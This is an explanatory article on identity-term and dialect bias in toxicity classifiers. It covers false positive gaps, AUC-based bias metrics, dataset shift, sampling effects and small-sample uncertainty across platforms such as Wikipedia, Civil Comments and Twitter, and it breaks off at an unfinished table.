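# Does Identity Bias in Toxicity Classifiers Carry Over from One Online Platform to Another?

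## Toxicity classifiers and how identity bias in them is measured

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores the text of an online comment by how likely readers are to find it rude, abusive or hateful. Websites use the scores to hide comments, hold them for a human moderator or sort a moderation queue. Researchers use them to estimate how much abuse a site contains.

Many of these classifiers give high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mention certain social groups. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of classifiers that rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. This is identity-term bias, a higher error rate on comments that mention an identity group. Dialect bias is a higher error rate on comments written in a particular dialect, whatever their topic.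 Most of the work on dialect bias concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans use.

Nearly all measurements of either bias come from a handful of datasets, each drawn from one or two platforms. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found that Twitter was the main source of data, largely because researchers once had easy access to it. So a claim that classifiers are biased against comments about gay people often rests only on tweets from 2017 or old arguments between Wikipedia editors. The claim may well hold on other platforms, but it has to be tested there.

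### From labelled comments to a decision

Toxicity classifiers are trained on people's judgements of comments. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) gathered 63 million comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. They paid crowd workers to judge whether about 116,000 of these comments contained a personal attack or harassment, with at least ten workers judging each comment. The model then learned which strings of characters were associated with "yes" votes. It used only the text, with no information about the author or the conversation, partly so that people could apply it outside Wikipedia.

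Annotators' votes can become training labels in two ways. If seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack, the majority label is "yes", and a model trained on such labels returns the probability that most annotators would call a comment an attack. The fractional label is 0.7, and a model trained on such labels returns the predicted share of annotators who would do so. Wulczyn and colleagues found that fractional labels worked better, even for predicting the majority's view. Their best model ranked the attack above the non-attack in 96.6% of pairs, compared with 95.9% for the same design trained on majority labels. With either kind of label, a score of 0.7 predicts how one annotator pool (the people whose judgements supply the labels) would vote, rather than measuring a property the comment has independently of its readers.

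To act on a score, a site picks a threshold, say 0.8, and takes some action on every comment above it. The effect of identity bias depends on that action. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, an inflated score for the word "gay" makes gay life harder to discuss there. If it only uses the scores to decide which comments moderators check first, comments containing the word may get published sooner than the rest.

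### Counting false positives

The most direct measure of bias looks at harmless comments. The false positive rate is the share of comments labelled non-toxic that the classifier flags as toxic. The false positive gap is that rate for comments about or by a group, minus the rate for all comments or for another group. Here are some invented counts for a site with 10,000 labelled comments, 300 of which mention gay people:

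| | Labelled non-toxic | Flagged, of these | Labelled toxic | Flagged, of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 9,000 | 450 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Comments that mention gay people | 200 | 60 | 100 | 90 |

The false positive rate is 5% (450/9,000) for all comments and 30% (60/200) for those that mention gay people, a gap of 25 percentage points.

Even a perfect classifier would flag a larger share of comments that mention gay people, because their base rate (the share labelled toxic) is 33%, against 10% for the site as a whole. Comparing the share of all comments flagged instead (50% against 12.5%) would therefore be a mistake.

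The gap is imprecise when the group is small. With only 200 harmless comments in the group, chance alone can move that 30% by about six points either way, and with 20 comments, by about twenty. The gap also depends on the threshold. If a site raises its threshold until it flags almost nothing, the gap shrinks towards zero even though the model hasn't changed.

### Template tests on a Wikipedia classifier

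*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) contains an early example of identity bias. Its classifier misjudged a tweet by a gay man who was pleased to see an openly queer actor in a leading role. The paper discusses this as one error among several.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) devised a way to measure this kind of error. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, and trained their models on 127,820 Wikipedia comments that raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man" because "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic training comments but only 0.5% of training comments overall. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then somewhat more than half of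 those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58), so a model that treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than not.

Their template test is a set of artificial sentences that differ only in the identity term they contain. The team wrote harmless patterns ("I am a [term] person, ask me anything") and toxic ones ("I hate all [term]"), then slotted in terms from a list of 51. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. If the classifier flags one version of a harmless sentence and passes another, only the term can be responsible. To sum up the bias in one number, the team took the difference between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, ignored the sign, and added up the differences:

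false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(term)|

They set the threshold where false positives and false negatives (toxic comments that the classifier misses) were equally common on ordinary Wikipedia comments.

To reduce the bias, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. This was enough to bring the share of toxic comments among those containing each term into line with the share in the whole dataset, separately for comments of different lengths. The team assumed that article text was non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. They also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages instead. The equality difference fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages and rose slightly, to 77.72, in the control. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed.

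The published totals exceed 51, the maximum for a single model when summing over 51 terms, so they presumably add together the ten training runs for each version. If so, a typical term's false positive rate was about 15 percentage points from the overall rate before the remedy and about 10 points after it. This is a real improvement, but a fair amount of bias remained, in a test that used very simple sentences and the same word list as the remedy.

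### Real comments and the three AUC measures

Template sentences don't resemble the way people argue online, so Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, built a test from Civil Comments, the archive of a company that ran comment sections for news sites. Crowd raters scored 1.8 million comments for toxicity and tagged 450,000 of them for the identities they mentioned. Raters catch phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of terms would miss.

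Raters judged 8.0% of all comments toxic, but 13.7% of those that mentioned women, 21.3% of those that mentioned transgender people and 28.4% of those that mentioned homosexuality. These figures are somewhat uncertain. *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (Kumar and Kumar, 2021) reports 19.0% for homosexuality, based on nearly the same number of comments from a competition version of the same data. Either the two teams turned votes into labels differently or one of the tables is wrong.

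Uneven base rates like these had undermined pinned AUC, a bias measure from the 2017 Wikipedia work, as its inventors later acknowledged. Borkan and colleagues proposed replacements that do not depend on how many toxic comments each group has, or on any threshold. They build on the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is no better than chance. The new measures control which set of comments each member of the pair comes from. "Subgroup" means comments that mention the group, "background" means the rest, and "positive" means toxic.

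| Measure | Toxic comment from | Harmless comment from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier cannot separate abuse from harmless talk about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | Harmless mentions of the group outscore real abuse, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Abuse that mentions the group scores below harmless comments, so false negatives are likely |

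For instance, suppose two harmless comments about Muslims score 0.3 and 0.7, and two toxic comments about something else score 0.6 and 0.9. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 0.7 and 0.6), so the BPSN AUC is 0.75.

The team applied the measures to two versions of the model behind Perspective API, Jigsaw's public scoring service. On template sentences, the first version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual" and 0.57 for "gay". An AUC of 0.43 is worse than chance, meaning that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher, more often than not, than a toxic sentence that didn't mention the word. A later version, which Jigsaw trained with the data-balancing remedy, reached 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay". Subgroup and BNSP AUCs were close to 1 throughout, so the bias was almost entirely a matter of false positives.

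A further measure, the average equality gap, compares harmless sentences with other harmless sentences, and it shows less improvement. For "gay" it barely moved, from 0.48 to 0.47 on a scale with a maximum of 0.5. Although the remedy had lowered the scores of harmless sentences containing "gay" below those of most real abuse, they still scored higher than other harmless sentences about 97% of the time.

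Both versions showed more bias on the real news comments than on templates, so the template results alone made the problem look closer to solved than it was. The worst-affected groups were largely the same in both tests. The later version did better on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its new data, but much less changed across comments of all lengths.

Newer architectures have reduced the problem but not removed it. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) compared 16 models in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*. The best one, based on the pretrained language model RoBERTa, had an overall AUC of 0.98, but its BPSN AUC, averaged over identity groups, was 0.90, compared with 0.96 for BNSP. An older type of network scored only 0.79 on BPSN. Models scored lowest on comments that mentioned black, homosexual, Muslim or white people.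 Kumar and Kumar had found much the same with smaller models, with an average subgroup AUC of 0.86 for comments about black people and 0.96 for comments about Christians. That white people are among the lowest-scoring groups suggests that heated argument about race may matter, as well as hostility to minorities. But all these models were trained and tested on Civil Comments, so these results are not evidence about any other platform.

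### Mentions, authors and labels

Bias against comments that mention a group, described so far, is different from bias against comments written by its members. A person can defend Muslims without being one, and a Black teenager can complain about homework in AAE without naming any group. Dixon and colleagues studied mentions because information about authors and readers is often unavailable. Researchers who study dialect have to estimate it, often with an automatic classifier that makes its own mistakes. There is no particular reason to expect a remedy for one of these biases to reduce the other. For example, balancing how often the word "black" appears in toxic and harmless comments doesn't teach a model anything about AAE grammar or spelling.

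Bias in the labels is harder to detect, because every measure above is calculated from the labels as if they were correct. Suppose raters label friendly comments in AAE as toxic. A classifier trained on those labels learns to flag such comments, and each flag counts as correct. If the classifier reproduces the raters' mistakes exactly, the false positive gap can be zero even though people are losing harmless comments.

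Mistaken labels can also count against a classifier. Davidson and colleagues found a tweet that their raters had labelled hate speech, although it was a complaint that nobody boycotted the "racist" Redskins, an American football team. The classifier put it in the milder "offensive" category, which counted as an error. Borkan and colleagues acknowledged that they were making a significant assumption in treating the labels as reliable, and they relied on having many ratings per comment. Many ratings average out careless raters but cannot correct a misunderstanding that most raters share.

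### The main datasets

Nine datasets supply most of the evidence on whether these biases carry over. The Wikipedia project produced several sets of labels. *Neural Character-based Composition Models for Abuse Detection* (2018) reports that the toxicity set has 159,686 comments, which equals the total number of training and test comments that Dixon and colleagues used. The Civil Comments text came from independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that most comments went to between three and ten raters.

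Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People*, labeled tweets using criteria drawn from critical race theory. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, started with seven labels and cut them to four after finding that crowd workers kept confusing them. The remaining datasets come from Gab, a lightly moderated social network; Stormfront, a white supremacist forum; and mixtures of platforms.

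| Dataset | Platform | Size | How researchers chose the comments | Labels | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia talk pages (toxicity) | English Wikipedia discussion pages | 159,686 comments | Random sample plus extra comments from banned users | Toxic (9.6%) or not | At least 10 crowd workers per comment |
| Civil Comments | News sites | About 1.8 million comments, 450,000 with identity tags | Archive of the comment service; models preselected some comments for identity tagging | Share of raters who find it toxic (8% of comments toxic) | Mostly 3 to 10 crowd raters per comment |
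| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | 16,914 tweets | Search for hate-related terms and users | Racist (12%), sexist (20%), neither | The researchers, with an outside reviewer |
| Davidson and colleagues | Twitter | 24,802 tweets | Tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a crowd-sourced list of hate terms | Hate speech (6%), offensive (77%), neither (17%) | 3 or more crowd workers per tweet |
| Founta and colleagues | Twitter | 80,000 tweets | 87.5% random, 12.5% with a very negative tone and an offensive word | Abusive, hateful, normal, spam | 5 crowd workers per tweet; 48% of workers from Venezuela |
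| Gab Hate Corpus | Gab | About 27,700 posts | Random sample | Attacks on human dignity, calls for violence, vulgar or offensive language | At least 3 trained annotators per post |
| Stormfront | Stormfront forum | About 10,000 sentences | Sample of posts from several sub-forums | Hate or not | A small research team |
| HateXplain | Twitter and Gab | About 20,000 posts | Search for listed words | Hateful, offensive, normal; also the target group and the words that prompted the label | 3 crowd workers per post |
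| Measuring Hate Speech | YouTube, Twitter, Reddit | About 50,000 comments | Sample enriched for likely hate speech | Continuous score built from ten survey questions | About 11,000 US crowd workers |

The datasets differ in nearly every column of the table, which is the main difficulty in comparing them. If "offensive" and "hate speech" both count as toxic, more than 80% of the Davidson tweets are toxic, compared with 8% of Civil Comments. When a bias measurement changes between two such datasets, the platform is only one possible reason.

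### Three questions inside "does it transfer?"

A property of a toxicity classifier transfers if it carries over to comments from a new platform and dataset. That property could be the classifier's accuracy, its bias pattern, or a reduction in its bias, and people who ask whether a classifier "transfers" don't always say which they mean.

Accuracy is the simplest property to test across platforms. Researchers can train a classifier on Wikipedia, test it on tweets, and measure how far the AUC drops. Shahi and Majchrzak repeat an earlier warning that work on a single platform doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. But a classifier can be accurate overall and still be biased. In the invented counts above, comments about gay people made up 3% of the total, so a classifier could misclassify most of them and still perform well on average.

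To test whether a bias pattern carries over, researchers check whether the same groups have higher error rates on the new source, and how much higher. They can run an already trained classifier on the new comments, which helps the operators of a site decide whether to adopt a tool built elsewhere. They can also train a separate classifier on each source and compare the results, which comes closer to testing whether online discussion produces the same bias everywhere.

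Some evidence suggests that identity bias depends mostly on the labelled data. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, trained the language model BERT on the Wikipedia toxicity comments. They found that the share of comments mentioning each identity term that were labelled toxic explained more of the false positive bias than the associations BERT had learned earlier from general text. That would make the bias fairly specific to each data source. But removing comments with identity terms from the training set reduced the bias only in models without that earlier training. So part of the bias seems to come from the language model's earlier training, and that part could appear on any platform.

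Checking whether a bias reduction carries over takes the most work, because it requires measuring the gap on both the original source and the new one, before and after the remedy. A small gap on the new source after the remedy is weak evidence that the remedy worked there, since the gap may have been small before. The Wikipedia remedy added passages to correct the share of comments containing particular words that were toxic in one collection. Those passages might not help on a platform where people use other words for the same groups or use the same words differently.

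## How the mix of comments on a platform changes measured bias

People on one site may mention gay people mostly when they introduce themselves, while people on another may do so mostly in arguments about marriage law or in insults. The mix of training comments determines what a classifier learns about a word, and the mix of test comments determines how often it has a chance to make a mistake. So two datasets can give quite different bias figures even if their raters would agree about every comment.

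### What the training mix teaches a classifier

Take a dataset with a base rate of 10%, so that the odds of a comment being toxic are 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, an identity term changes those odds according to how much more often it occurs in toxic comments than in non-toxic ones:

odds of toxicity given the term = overall odds × (share of toxic comments with the term ÷ share of non-toxic comments with the term)

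| Toxic comments with the term | Non-toxic comments with the term | Effect on the odds | Probability of toxicity given the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | Triples them | 25% |
| 3% | 3% | None | 10% |
| 2% | 4% | Halves them | About 5% |

If a classifier used only this term, the term would raise a comment's toxicity score in the first dataset, have no effect in the second and lower the score in the third. Real classifiers use the whole comment, but the association still affects the score, probably most in short comments with little other information, like "I am gay".

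All three cases occur in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used. By the same estimate, about 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 48% for "queer", 19% for "muslim", 11% for "black" and 3% for "bisexual" (a figure based on only one or two toxic comments). So "black" was hardly a sign of toxicity on Wikipedia. In Civil Comments, a set of news comments, *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) counted about 28% of comments about black people as toxic, against 11% overall. The comparison is rough, because the Wikipedia figure counts a word that often just names a colour, while the Civil Comments figure relies on raters' identity tags. Still, a model trained on Civil Comments sees a much stronger association between mentions of black people and toxicity.

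*HateCheck* (2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, compares two BERT models trained on different collections of tweets. On 19 harmless sentences with a reclaimed form of the n-word, the model trained on the Davidson dataset got 17 right, while the model trained on the Founta dataset got none right. On reclaimed uses of "queer", the Davidson model got none right and the Founta model got 73% right. The two datasets also define hate differently, so the mix of tweets may not fully explain these differences.

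### One classifier on two platforms

Suppose we test the same classifier on different sets of comments. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 5% of self-descriptions, 20% of political arguments and 50% of reclaimed slurs, and that every harmless comment about some group is one of these three types.

| Type of harmless comment | Wrongly flagged | Share on platform A | Share on platform B |
|---|---|---|---|
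| Self-descriptions | 5% | 70% | 20% |
| Political arguments | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| **False positive rate for the group** | | **11%** | **29%** |

The group's false positive rate is the average of the three error rates, weighted by the shares (for platform A, 0.70 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.05 × 50% = 11%). If the rate for all comments is 10% on both platforms, the false positive gap is 1 point on A and 19 points on B. Someone with data only from A would conclude that the classifier is nearly unbiased, although it treats any given comment the same way on both platforms.

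The invented error rates are plausible. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports how often language models misjudged each type of HateCheck sentence, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8% of neutral statements about a group, such as "We are a group of [IDENTITY]" (*Checking HateCheck*, 2022), 15% of positive statements, 71% of reclaimed slurs and 94% of sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. If neutral statements made up 90% of harmless mentions on a site, and reclaimed slurs and condemning quotations 5% each, Llama-3's false positive rate would be about 15%. If the shares were 50%, 25% and 25%, it would be about 45%. The three models tested are older, so current models may have different error rates, but all three did worst on quoted hate speech.

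A classifier's error rate can differ even among reclaimed slurs. In the HateCheck results, Perspective API correctly classified 73% of harmless sentences with a reclaimed "bitch" but none with the reclaimed n-word. Its measured bias on a platform would therefore depend on which slurs people there have reclaimed.

If researchers know the type of each comment, they can compare error rates on the same mix of comments. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe doing this by weighting the whole population's comments to match the mix of the group's comments. The same method works across platforms. If researchers weight platform B's comments to match platform A's 70/25/5 mix, both false positive rates are 11%. Any difference that remained after weighting would need another explanation.

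Weighting needs some comments of each type in both sets, and people outside a community may write almost none of its reclaimed slurs. Weighting can also hide a real fault, since a classifier that gets half of all reclaimed slurs wrong is failing the people who use them, however rare or common those slurs are. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a weighted comparison can't separate errors caused by a poorly fitted model from errors that no model could avoid, and they recommend using it alongside the ordinary comparison.

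Even a model that knows the exact probability that raters will call a comment toxic, and flags everything above 50%, makes some unavoidable errors. If half the comments about one group are borderline, with a 60% chance of a toxic label, and the rest have a 10% chance, the model's false positive rate for that group is 31% (0.20/0.65). If only a tenth of the comments about another group are borderline, the rate for that group is 5%. The gap between the groups is 26 points, even though no model could predict the raters' labels better. Pfohl and colleagues show more generally that the best possible predictor usually has unequal false positive rates when the groups' data differ. A site might still decide that a 31% rate is unacceptable, but it couldn't fix the problem with a more accurate model of the same labels.

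### Covariate, label and concept shift

The definitions below describe ways two datasets can differ, where x is a comment and y is its label. They follow *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), which calls label shift "prior probability shift".

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In terms of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
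| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | People write different kinds of comments, but any given comment would get the same label |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Toxicity is more or less common, but toxic comments look the same as before, and so do harmless ones |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x) | The same comments get different labels |

Platforms A and B are an example of covariate shift because the three types of comment are non-toxic on both platforms but occur in different proportions.

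If two platforms differ only in their share of toxic comments (pure label shift), a fixed classifier will have the same false positive rate on both, because that rate depends only on the non-toxic comments, which look the same. But a moderator can trust its flags less on the platform where toxic comments are rarer. For a classifier that catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, about 64% of flags are correct when 10% of comments are toxic, compared with about 10% of flags when 0.7% of comments are toxic.

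That lower base rate is realistic. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, and on average 0.7% were hateful. Average precision (roughly, the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all thresholds) was 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on academic datasets. Label shift explains only part of that drop. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, and people often attacked groups that academic datasets don't emphasise.

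Label shift also affects training. If a term triples the odds that a comment is toxic, a comment containing it has a 25% probability of being toxic when the base rate is 10%. That probability rises to 62% when the base rate is 35%, about the share of abusive tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset.

The 6%/2%, 3%/3% and 2%/4% example is harder to classify. For a model whose only input is the term, it is concept shift, because the base rate stays at 10% while what the term indicates about toxicity changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define a second version of concept shift that covers this case, in which P(x given y) changes and P(y) doesn't. For a model that uses whole comments, it may only be covariate shift, since people could be writing different sentences around the same word while raters judge each sentence as they always did. A model that uses whole comments could therefore handle a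 change that causes errors in a term-only model. But if an identical comment is an insult on one site and a friendly greeting on another, no model that uses only the text can classify it correctly on both, and new labels are needed.

### Reversing the link between identity and toxicity

Adragna and colleagues tested what happens when identity mentions predict toxicity in training and predict harmlessness afterwards. All their comments came from Civil Comments, so the platform, the raters and the labelling rule stayed the same. They built two training sets and a test set of equal size. In each one, half the comments were toxic and half were about a chosen identity. Only the link between the two changed:

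| | Identity comments that are toxic | Other comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| First training set | 80% | 20% |
| Second training set | 90% | 10% |
| Test set | 10% | 90% |

A classifier that labeled every comment that mentions an identity as toxic, and every other comment as harmless, would be right 85% of the time on the training data and 10% of the time on the test data.

The team compared two ways of training a simple model (logistic regression on numerical summaries of each comment). Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the lowest average error over all the training comments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for signals that work equally well in each training set. It minimises

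Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

where R_e is the model's error on training set e and Φ is the model. The second term measures how much that training set would benefit from scaling the model's output up or down, and λ sets how heavily this counts. Identity mentions are a stronger signal in the second training set than in the first, so no single scaling suits both, and a model that relies on them pays a penalty.

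The table gives accuracy on held-out comments that follow the training pattern and on comments that reverse it. The equalized odds distance averages the differences in false positive rate and false negative rate between identity comments and other comments. Zero means equal error rates, and 100 is the maximum.

| Identity | Accuracy, training pattern (ERM / IRM) | Accuracy, reversed pattern (ERM / IRM) | Equalized odds distance, reversed pattern (ERM / IRM) |
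|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% / 80.6% | 48.2% / 58.1% | 49.6 / 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7% / 81.1% | 48.6% / 57.0% | 48.8 / 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% / 78.7% | 55.7% / 60.5% | 38.2 / 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% / 80.3% | 63.0% / 62.5% | 26.9 / 25.0 |

With ordinary training, accuracy for the Black and Muslim categories fell from about 85% to slightly below chance. IRM recovered 5 to 10 percentage points for three of the four identities and reduced the difference in error rates, but it had almost no effect on results for comments about neurodiverse people. Accuracy with IRM also stayed far below the team's estimated ceiling of roughly 80%, which came from a model trained and tested on comments that mentioned no identity.

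To check that identity was the cause, the team gave both models an explicit indicator of whether each comment was about the identity. Accuracy on the reversed pattern dropped by a further 8 to 16 points with ordinary training and 2 to 6 points with IRM, so IRM did rely less on identity.

IRM apparently relied on the length of the comment instead. The team represented each comment as a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) and either added them up or averaged them. The sum and the average point in the same direction, but only the sum grows with the number of words. IRM scored 62.3% on the reversed pattern with sums, but 50%, which is chance, on both patterns with averages. Ordinary training with averages scored 12%, close to the 10% expected from a model that uses only identity.

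Relying on comment length is a rather disappointing way to make a classifier fair. Length happened to predict toxicity in both training sets because both came from the same news sites, and Adragna and colleagues doubted that it would work on Twitter, which limits the length of tweets. The two sets of Civil Comments data differed only in the feature the model was meant to ignore, so the method could not learn that the link between length and toxicity was also specific to those sites.

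The IRM results also look somewhat better than they should, because the team tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best partly by their accuracy on the reversed comments, which nobody would have when moving to a new site. The reversal is also far more extreme than any difference likely between two real platforms. Still, the experiment shows that changing the mix of comments can severely reduce a classifier's accuracy and create a large bias, even when the platform and labels stay the same. Because every comment kept its label, the change is covariate shift for an ideal reader of the full text, but it worked like concept shift for these simple models.

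### Keyword searches and prolific users

Some real datasets are almost as lopsided as those, though not by design. Abuse is rare, so a random sample contains little of it. Many researchers have therefore searched for keywords that tend to occur in abuse, or collected posts from users with a record of abusive posts. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined how these sampling methods affect six datasets, training the same type of classifier on each.

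The Waseem and Hovy dataset was the most biased. The search terms used to collect it returned many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, so the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In the Founta dataset, which is also from Twitter but much closer to a random sample, the top words were nearly all swear words and insults.

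Wiegand and colleagues then ran the Waseem-trained classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them. When the team read the tweets, at most 5% were abusive, so the false positive rate was 68% or more. Football fans aren't an identity group in the usual sense, but the same mechanism makes "gay" look toxic to a classifier. Identity terms were affected too. In another dataset, where 14% of posts were abusive, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts, which makes the odds of abuse about 24 times as high as in the dataset overall. In a set of Facebook comments, ordinary Arabic first names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse.

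A few users can distort a dataset just as badly. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. If the same person's tweets are in both the training and test sets, a classifier can score well by recognising that person's usual topics and phrasing.

Testing on other datasets exposes the problem. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of abuse caught, averaged over the abusive and harmless classes:

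| Trained on | Tested on Founta | Tested on Waseem and Hovy |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85.8 | 60.3 |
| Founta (Twitter) | 87.3 | 64.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | 60.9 | 80.5 |

Accuracy transferred well from Wikipedia to the Founta tweets but badly between two sets of tweets. So whether two datasets come from the same platform doesn't determine how well accuracy transfers between them. The datasets also differ in how they were labelled, not just in how they were collected. Wiegand and colleagues merged each dataset's categories into "abuse" and "no abuse" and argued that this removed differences between the labelling schemes. Some differences must remain, because a tweet can meet Waseem and Hovy's criteria for sexism without a crowd worker considering it abusive.

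Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to isolate the effect of collection by drawing different samples from the same source. On Wikipedia, the F1 score for the abusive class was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with samples built around topics such as immigration and feminism. On Civil Comments, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9. Topic sampling made abuse harder to detect on both, but the difference between the two sources was larger, and they concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. That seems right for their data, but they could only resample comments someone else had already collected. Their topic samples were 6% and 9% abusive, far below the 35% in the Waseem and Hovy data, and they didn't study tweets dominated by three people. The two sources also differed in their raters and rating instructions,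 not just in platform.

Neither study measured identity bias directly. Park, Shin and Fung (2018) measured it in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, using 1,152 template sentences that differed only in gender terms. They trained the same three model designs once on the sexist and neutral tweets from the Waseem and Hovy collection and once on the Founta tweets. With the same word vectors, the false positive rates for male and female terms differed by 25 to 31 percentage points after training on the first dataset and by 2 to 4 points after the second. The bias was always against female terms. Both datasets again came from Twitter, but the first was also much smaller and its labels were specifically about sexism.

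Some later projects have planned for this. *NaijaHate* (2024), a dataset of Nigerian tweets, includes tweets found by searching for community names together with hateful words. It also includes 50 random tweets naming each community, added to keep the classifier from associating the name itself with hate.

Keyword sampling distorts test sets as well. If the test comments were collected by searching for slurs, the harmless ones will largely be comments that reclaim or quote slurs, as on platform B, and the false positive rate will be too high for the platform as a whole. A random sample avoids this, but it still represents only the users and period it came from. In Tonneau and colleagues' random sample of tweets, all from the same day, religious hatred made up 41% of hate speech in India and was absent from the Kenyan sample, so results from Twitter users in one country may hardly apply to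 those in another.

### When chance looks like a platform difference

Random samples bring their own difficulty, which is that they contain few comments about any one group. Suppose a researcher finds 200 non-toxic comments about a group on some platform, and the classifier flags 30 of them, a false positive rate of 15%. The 95% interval is

15% ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 15% ± 5 points

so the true rate could easily be 10% or 20%. A comparison of two such platforms is less certain still, with a margin of about 7 points. If the second platform's rate is 21%, the difference may be nothing but luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 15% and 20%, the researcher would need roughly 900 harmless comments about the group from each platform.

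Few datasets have that many comments about smaller groups. Duchêne and colleagues report that 2,759 of the roughly 450,000 Civil Comments with identity tags mention transgender people. A set of 20,000 comments with the same proportion would contain about 120 such comments, fewer than 100 of them harmless. Duchêne and colleagues evaluated only identities with more than 500 test comments.

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculated that it would take 11,903 examples to establish a 5-point difference in accuracy with 95% confidence. His calculation was for a different language task, and the figure is deliberately cautious because it assumes the greatest possible variability and uses a bound that holds for any sample size. The usual approximation gives about 1,500. By either figure, the test sets he examined were large enough to establish only large biases.

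The problem gets worse when researchers compare many groups and report the largest gap. Suppose a classifier has an underlying false positive rate of 15% for each of ten groups, so it is not biased between them. With 200 harmless comments per group, the highest and lowest measured rates will typically be about 8 percentage points apart. With 50 per group, they will be about 16 points apart, so a smaller platform will look twice as biased only because it has fewer comments.

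Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this affects most of the common ways to summarise differences between groups. For the variance, the expected excess is easy to state:

expected measured variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

The proposed correction subtracts an estimate of the sampling variance. A second correction is added for methods that calculate uncertainty by resampling the data. In a test on income data, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

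These calculations all assume that comments are independent. If ten people wrote the 200 comments, and each has a style that the classifier consistently scores high or low, the real margin of error could be several times larger. Wiegand and colleagues suggested capping the number of posts per author in training data, and a similar cap would help here.

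## How community norms change what counts as toxic

In the example of platforms A and B, only the mix of comments differed, and each comment had the same label on both. But the right label can also depend on the setting. "Sit down, bitch" is an attack when a stranger posts it under a woman's photo, and usually a joke when one drag queen posts it to another. Many people on an LGBTQ forum describe themselves as "queer", but elsewhere the word can still be an insult. "You're trash" may be banter among friends who play a game together, but it could drive a newcomer away.

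Differences in what communities consider toxic are a form of concept shift, and they change a classifier's measured bias even if the communities post exactly the same text. Suppose a general forum and an LGBTQ forum have the same 100 comments containing "queer", and a classifier flags the same 40 on each. Members of the general forum consider 35 of the comments toxic. Members of the LGBTQ forum recognise most of those 35 as jokes or reclaimed speech and consider only 10 toxic.

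| | Labelled toxic | Flagged, of these | Labelled non-toxic | Flagged, of these | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
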